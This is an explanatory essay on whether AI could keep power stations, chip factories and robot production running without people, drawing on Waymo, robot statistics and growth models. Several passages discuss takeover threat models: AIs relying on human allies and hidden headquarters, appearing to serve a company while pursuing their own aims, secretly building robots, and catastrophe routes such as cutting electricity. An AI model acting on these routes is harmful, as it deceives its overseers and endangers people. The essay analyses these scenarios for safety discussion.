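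Waymo's record is good evidence that a machine can match ordinary people's reliability at a physical skill, even among strangers who don't always follow the rules. Reaching that point took two decades and a great deal of money, including $16 billion from investors in February 2026 alone. Other skills may take less time, since engineers can reuse much of what they have learned. But driving is unusually well suited to automation, because it has few controls, written rules and the same basic task in every city. House cleaning, by contrast, involves hundreds of different tasks, most of which require touching things.

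Taxi drivers occasionally have to get out of the car. A Waymo car can't drive away if a passenger forgets to shut the door, and in early 2026 the company was paying DoorDash couriers in Atlanta to close doors left open.

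## Keeping power stations and chip factories running without people

Waymo's cars depend on people for more than closing their doors. Mechanics repair them, power companies supply their electricity, and factories in several countries make their computers. No single person could do all of this work, so it is a good test of the broadest version of the claim, that AI could do whatever people do together.

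AI systems depend on power stations and chip factories because they run on chips that wear out, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. They would be self-sufficient if they and their machines could maintain and replace themselves without human labour.

### From a failed chip to a quartz mine

When a chip in a data centre fails, software detects the failure and moves the work to another chip. A technician then has to find the right cabinet, disconnect cables and coolant hoses, slide out a heavy tray, replace the part and test it. When Rivière and Denain reviewed robots' abilities in February 2026, robots still had serious trouble connecting the cables inside a computer, even in the lab.

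Chip faults are common. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted work on 16,384 chips 220 times in 54 days. That comes to about nine faults a year for every hundred chips, though a restart fixes some of them. Operators can also leave broken parts where they are. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Orkney and left it there for two years. The servers failed at an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. But a data centre that nobody repairs will eventually run out of working chips.

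If the replacement is an Nvidia chip, it probably came from one of TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers around these factories in sealed pods. People mostly look after the machines, and hardly touch a wafer during the three months or so it takes to finish one. The most complicated machines print the smallest patterns onto the wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each has about 100,000 parts and produces its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so specialists have to clean or replace the mirror.

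ASML buys its mirrors and lasers from German companies. The wafers begin as silicon melted in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of it from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the area and stopped the mines for about two weeks, while people restored the power and cleared the roads.

Every step also needs electricity. Operators can run many wind, solar and hydroelectric plants remotely, but crews still have to repair turbine blades, cut trees back from power lines and replace transformers that may weigh hundreds of tonnes. The plants' controls contain chips, so the chip factories and power stations depend on each other.

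Machines already do much of the routine work in this chain, and people do most of the repairs and unplanned work. Automating most of the chain would not make an AI self-sufficient, because without people it would have nobody to supply the parts it could not make. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, NASA's report on a 1980 summer study, describes a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. Its designers expected it to make most of its own parts but to import a few difficult ones, such as microchips, from Earth.

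### Lee's objection

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argued in 2023 that this dependence makes an AI takeover much less likely than many people fear. He said that few robots, if any, were agile and dexterous enough to repair overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI that got rid of people would therefore soon lose its electricity and computers.

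Lee also doubted that an AI could secretly build machines to replace or defeat people. Replying to a reader who mentioned Karnofsky's essay, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers trying to build an army of robots. In most developed countries it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were building, and some would tell the government. If the AI chose an empty island instead, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could produce guns, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

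Waymo's taxis make the trucks on Lee's list look less difficult to automate than they did in 2023, but repair work is still hard for robots. His argument about secrecy is convincing if the AI starts with nothing, but weak if people build the robots openly to sell them, as Figure and others now do. Lee accepts much of this. He told another reader that people would plausibly be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and he proposes keeping it away from weapons and other key infrastructure.

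One of his readers proposed going further and banning robots with enough dexterity to maintain computers, so that AI would always need people. Another thought that requiring an on-site operator for each group of repair robots would be enough. The first replied that inspectors could detect dexterity more easily than a hidden wireless connection. Either rule would be hard to keep in place, because a robot that can repair a server can do a lot of other valuable work.

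### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's answer to doubts about AI's physical power begins with numbers. On Cold Takes, his blog, he argues that training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already own enough computers to run an enormous number of copies. He assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run the AI for

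$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 320 \text{ million years},$$

or 320 million copies for a year each. He compares this to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and expects the copies to earn money and rent more computers.

Karnofsky took his method from Cotra's report on forecasting AI and chose figures for an AI that arrives around 2036. The number of copies depends heavily on those figures. At Carlsmith's central estimate of $10^{15}$ operations per second for matching the brain, the same computers could run about 32 million copies. If training also took only $10^{27}$ operations, they could run about 32,000. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his own, because training would take more computation.

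All these copies would need a lot of upkeep. Performing $10^{30}$ operations in a year would take about 14 million of Nvidia's B200 chips running at full speed. At a kilowatt each, they would use 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of fourteen large nuclear reactors. At Meta's rate of faults per chip, there would be about 3,500 faults a day. The copies could diagnose them all, but they would need a robot or a person to replace any parts.

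Karnofsky expects the AIs to begin by relying on human allies who hold property in their own names. That property could become an "AI headquarters" with servers and robot factories, and the authorities might struggle to recognise the danger. The AIs could also stay on a company's computers and appear to still be working for it.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) present a more open version of the same idea in *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. In the first of their three stages of growth, AI directs human workers. They argue that better direction could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years, before robots take over the manual work. David Manheim objected that they had assumed too little variation between workers. If the best workers are many times better than average, AI that brought others up to their level could increase output even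 more.

The biology trial gives reason to doubt that this would happen quickly, because mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent technicians in eight weeks. Trained workers are a better prospect because they already have the manual skills, so the AI would only have to organise their work. An AI could keep the power stations and chip factories running this way for as long as people cooperated, but it would not be self-sufficient.

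### The robots that exist now

Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the total had more than doubled in seven years.

Unlike the fixed arms that make up most of this total, humanoid robots could in principle use the same tools, ladders and doorways as people. The federation reported that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold for commercial and professional work in 2025, and judged that most of their uses were specialised and often needed teleoperation (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Sales have risen quickly since, but estimates differ. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews,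 2026) gives worldwide estimates of 19,100 and just over 22,000 from two research firms, while a Chinese industry group claims more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. A third firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, up 432% in a year (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026).

Many of these robots don't do productive work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to produce training data. Carmakers were trying out a few robots in each plant, or a few dozen at most.

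Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes one of the longest trials, an 11-month deployment of the company's earlier robot, Figure 02, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot eventually worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. It loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, and helped to produce more than 30,000 cars, at about three parts per car. According to BMW Group, the job in an earlier trial at the plant was to place sheet-metal parts into fixtures.

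The trial is good evidence that humanoid robots can do one factory job for months. It is much weaker evidence about their reliability because, as Assembly Magazine points out, Figure did not publish data on how well the robots met their targets. The forearm broke more often than any other part, and a person presumably repaired it. The designers had to fit several joints into the forearm while keeping it cool.

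### Robots that build robots

An economy that ran without people would need far more machines than this. Take one billion as a round number, about one for every five people of working age. Getting there from five million means multiplying the stock by 200, which takes

$$\log_2 200 \approx 7.6 \text{ doublings}.$$

At the present growth rate of 9% a year, that would take

$$\frac{\ln 200}{\ln 1.09} \approx 61 \text{ years}.$$

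If the stock doubled every year instead, it would take under eight years. Machines would also need replacing. If each lasted 12 years, factories would have to make about 83 million a year, close to the number of motor vehicles the world makes now, just to keep the total at a billion.

Davidson and Hadshar expect roughly yearly doubling in their second stage, when AI-controlled robots build more robots and the factories that make them. They argue this could happen with existing physical technology once AI can do all the thinking. In their third stage, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. They used how fast living things reproduce as a guide to this speed. A reader objected that evolution did not select for the fastest possible design, so a superintelligent AI might do better.

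The physicist Damon Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes a more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces the workers with robots and computers, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it used its output to make more of itself. He finds that it could double in about a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time.

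A simplified version with only one industry shows why growth could speed up so much. Suppose that each dollar of equipment produces $k$ dollars of goods a year, that a share $a$ of those goods goes on materials and energy, and that a share $\delta$ of the equipment wears out. If the owners reinvest a share $s$ of what is left after materials and energy, the equipment grows at the rate

$$g = s\,k\,(1-a) - \delta.$$

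With the invented figures $k = 1.6$, $a = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, if people consume four fifths of what is left and reinvest the rest, $g$ is 0.06 and the stock doubles in about 12 years. If they reinvest everything, $g$ is 0.7 and the stock doubles in about one year. People don't reinvest everything today because a new factory is useless without workers. If factories could also make the workers, doing so would be worthwhile.

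Binder does not expect yearly doubling to begin as soon as human-level AI arrives, because factories would first have to make the robots, and there are too few machine tools to do that. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, and the output of the whole economy takes several years to double. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. He calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it works around the clock and replaces someone who earns $30 an hour. But a robot that worked at a fifth of the speed, and only for the 50 hours a week that Figure's robot spent at BMW, would take about two years.

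Binder acknowledges in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind his article, that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. He thinks this is because they refuse to assume that AI will be able to do all the mental work people do. But granting that assumption doesn't make the rest of his scenario likely. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

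Chips may be the hardest thing to double. A reader of Binder's series suspected that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck but doubted it would prevent fairly fast growth. Input-output tables are a poor way to settle this because they measure how many dollars' worth of machinery a chip factory buys, not how long it would take to set up a second company that could make what ASML makes.

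Binder argues that people could get around any bottleneck by doing the tasks robots can't. If robots could do 19 tasks out of 20, the workers they freed could all move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes those workers can learn the remaining task. It also works only while there are people, so an economy with one such task left could grow very large and still be unable to run without them.

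For the next few years, the supply of parts and factories for robots is a more immediate limit. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly manufacturers could respond if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run it.

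Denain and Rivière think that if demand took off at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even at ten million a year, reaching a billion would take a century. Their estimates mostly leave out robots helping to build other robots, which they expect to matter only after several waves of production. Wartime experience suggests that output of a single product can grow fast. American fighter plane production grew by 25% a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War, and then by 180% a year. But the government redirected much of the economy to achieve this, and people did the work.

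### Why more machines don't mean more skills

A billion robots that can load sheet metal could not clean one of ASML's mirrors. The count matters only if the machines can do the whole range of jobs that the chain needs. Suppose that keeping it running at full output takes $r_1$ hours a day of one skill, $r_2$ of another, and so on, and that the machines can supply $m_1, m_2, \dots$ hours of each. If no skill can replace another, the share of full output they can sustain is at most

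$$\min\left(\frac{m_1}{r_1},\, \frac{m_2}{r_2},\, \dots,\, \frac{m_n}{r_n}\right).$$

If no machine can do job $i$, so that $m_i$ is zero, production stops once the existing parts wear out, even if there are far more robots than needed for every other job. Doubling the number of machines doesn't help, because $m_i$ stays at zero.

The count can also make progress look slower than it is, because robots can copy skills. A company that teaches one robot to replace a server's memory can install the same software overnight on every robot with a similar body, whereas each human technician has to learn the job. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model even folded shirts with robot arms for which it had no folding data. Robots could therefore quickly gain many skills while their number stayed the same. Repairs that must be done by touch or that come up once in ten years would probably be automated last,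 because they provide the least training data.

### Causing a catastrophe and surviving it

Lee's objection is about what happens to an AI after it has got rid of people. An AI could be capable of doing people great harm even if it couldn't survive afterwards.

| Scenario | Does the AI need to manage without people? |
|---|---|
| An AI breaks into power companies and cuts off the electricity | No, although it may cut off its own supply |
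| An AI helps a person to make a biological weapon | No |
| AIs gain control of governments and companies while people keep working | No, but they need enough people to cooperate |
| An AI kills or disables nearly everyone and keeps running | Yes, before its equipment wears out |

Lee's objection applies only to the last of these. Even in that case, an AI's need for people protects them only if the AI wants to keep running and understands what that takes. An AI that did not care whether it survived, or that wrongly believed its robots could handle the repairs, would have no reason to hold back. The objection also assumes present technology. Yudkowsky's molecular machines, if anyone could make them, might replace the whole supply chain from the quartz mine onwards.

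The AI would not have to be self-sufficient on the first day. Karnofsky suggests that a large population of AIs could live in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. If they ran on 10,000 chips with their own solar panels and batteries, and 9% of the working chips failed each year without being replaced, about 39% would still be working after ten years. A store of spare parts would keep the chips running longer. During those years the AI would have to get a chip industry running with whatever robots it had, which would also be wearing out.

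The AI would inherit the factories without the people who know how to run them. Replying to readers of another article in Understanding AI, Lee pointed out that important knowledge is scattered in small pieces throughout an organisation or an industry, and that workers couldn't put some of it into words even if they wanted to. An AI on its own might need years of trial and error to recover that knowledge, and the speed of its experiments would also limit it. An AI that had spent the previous decade directing those workers and watching their repairs through cameras would already have much of it.
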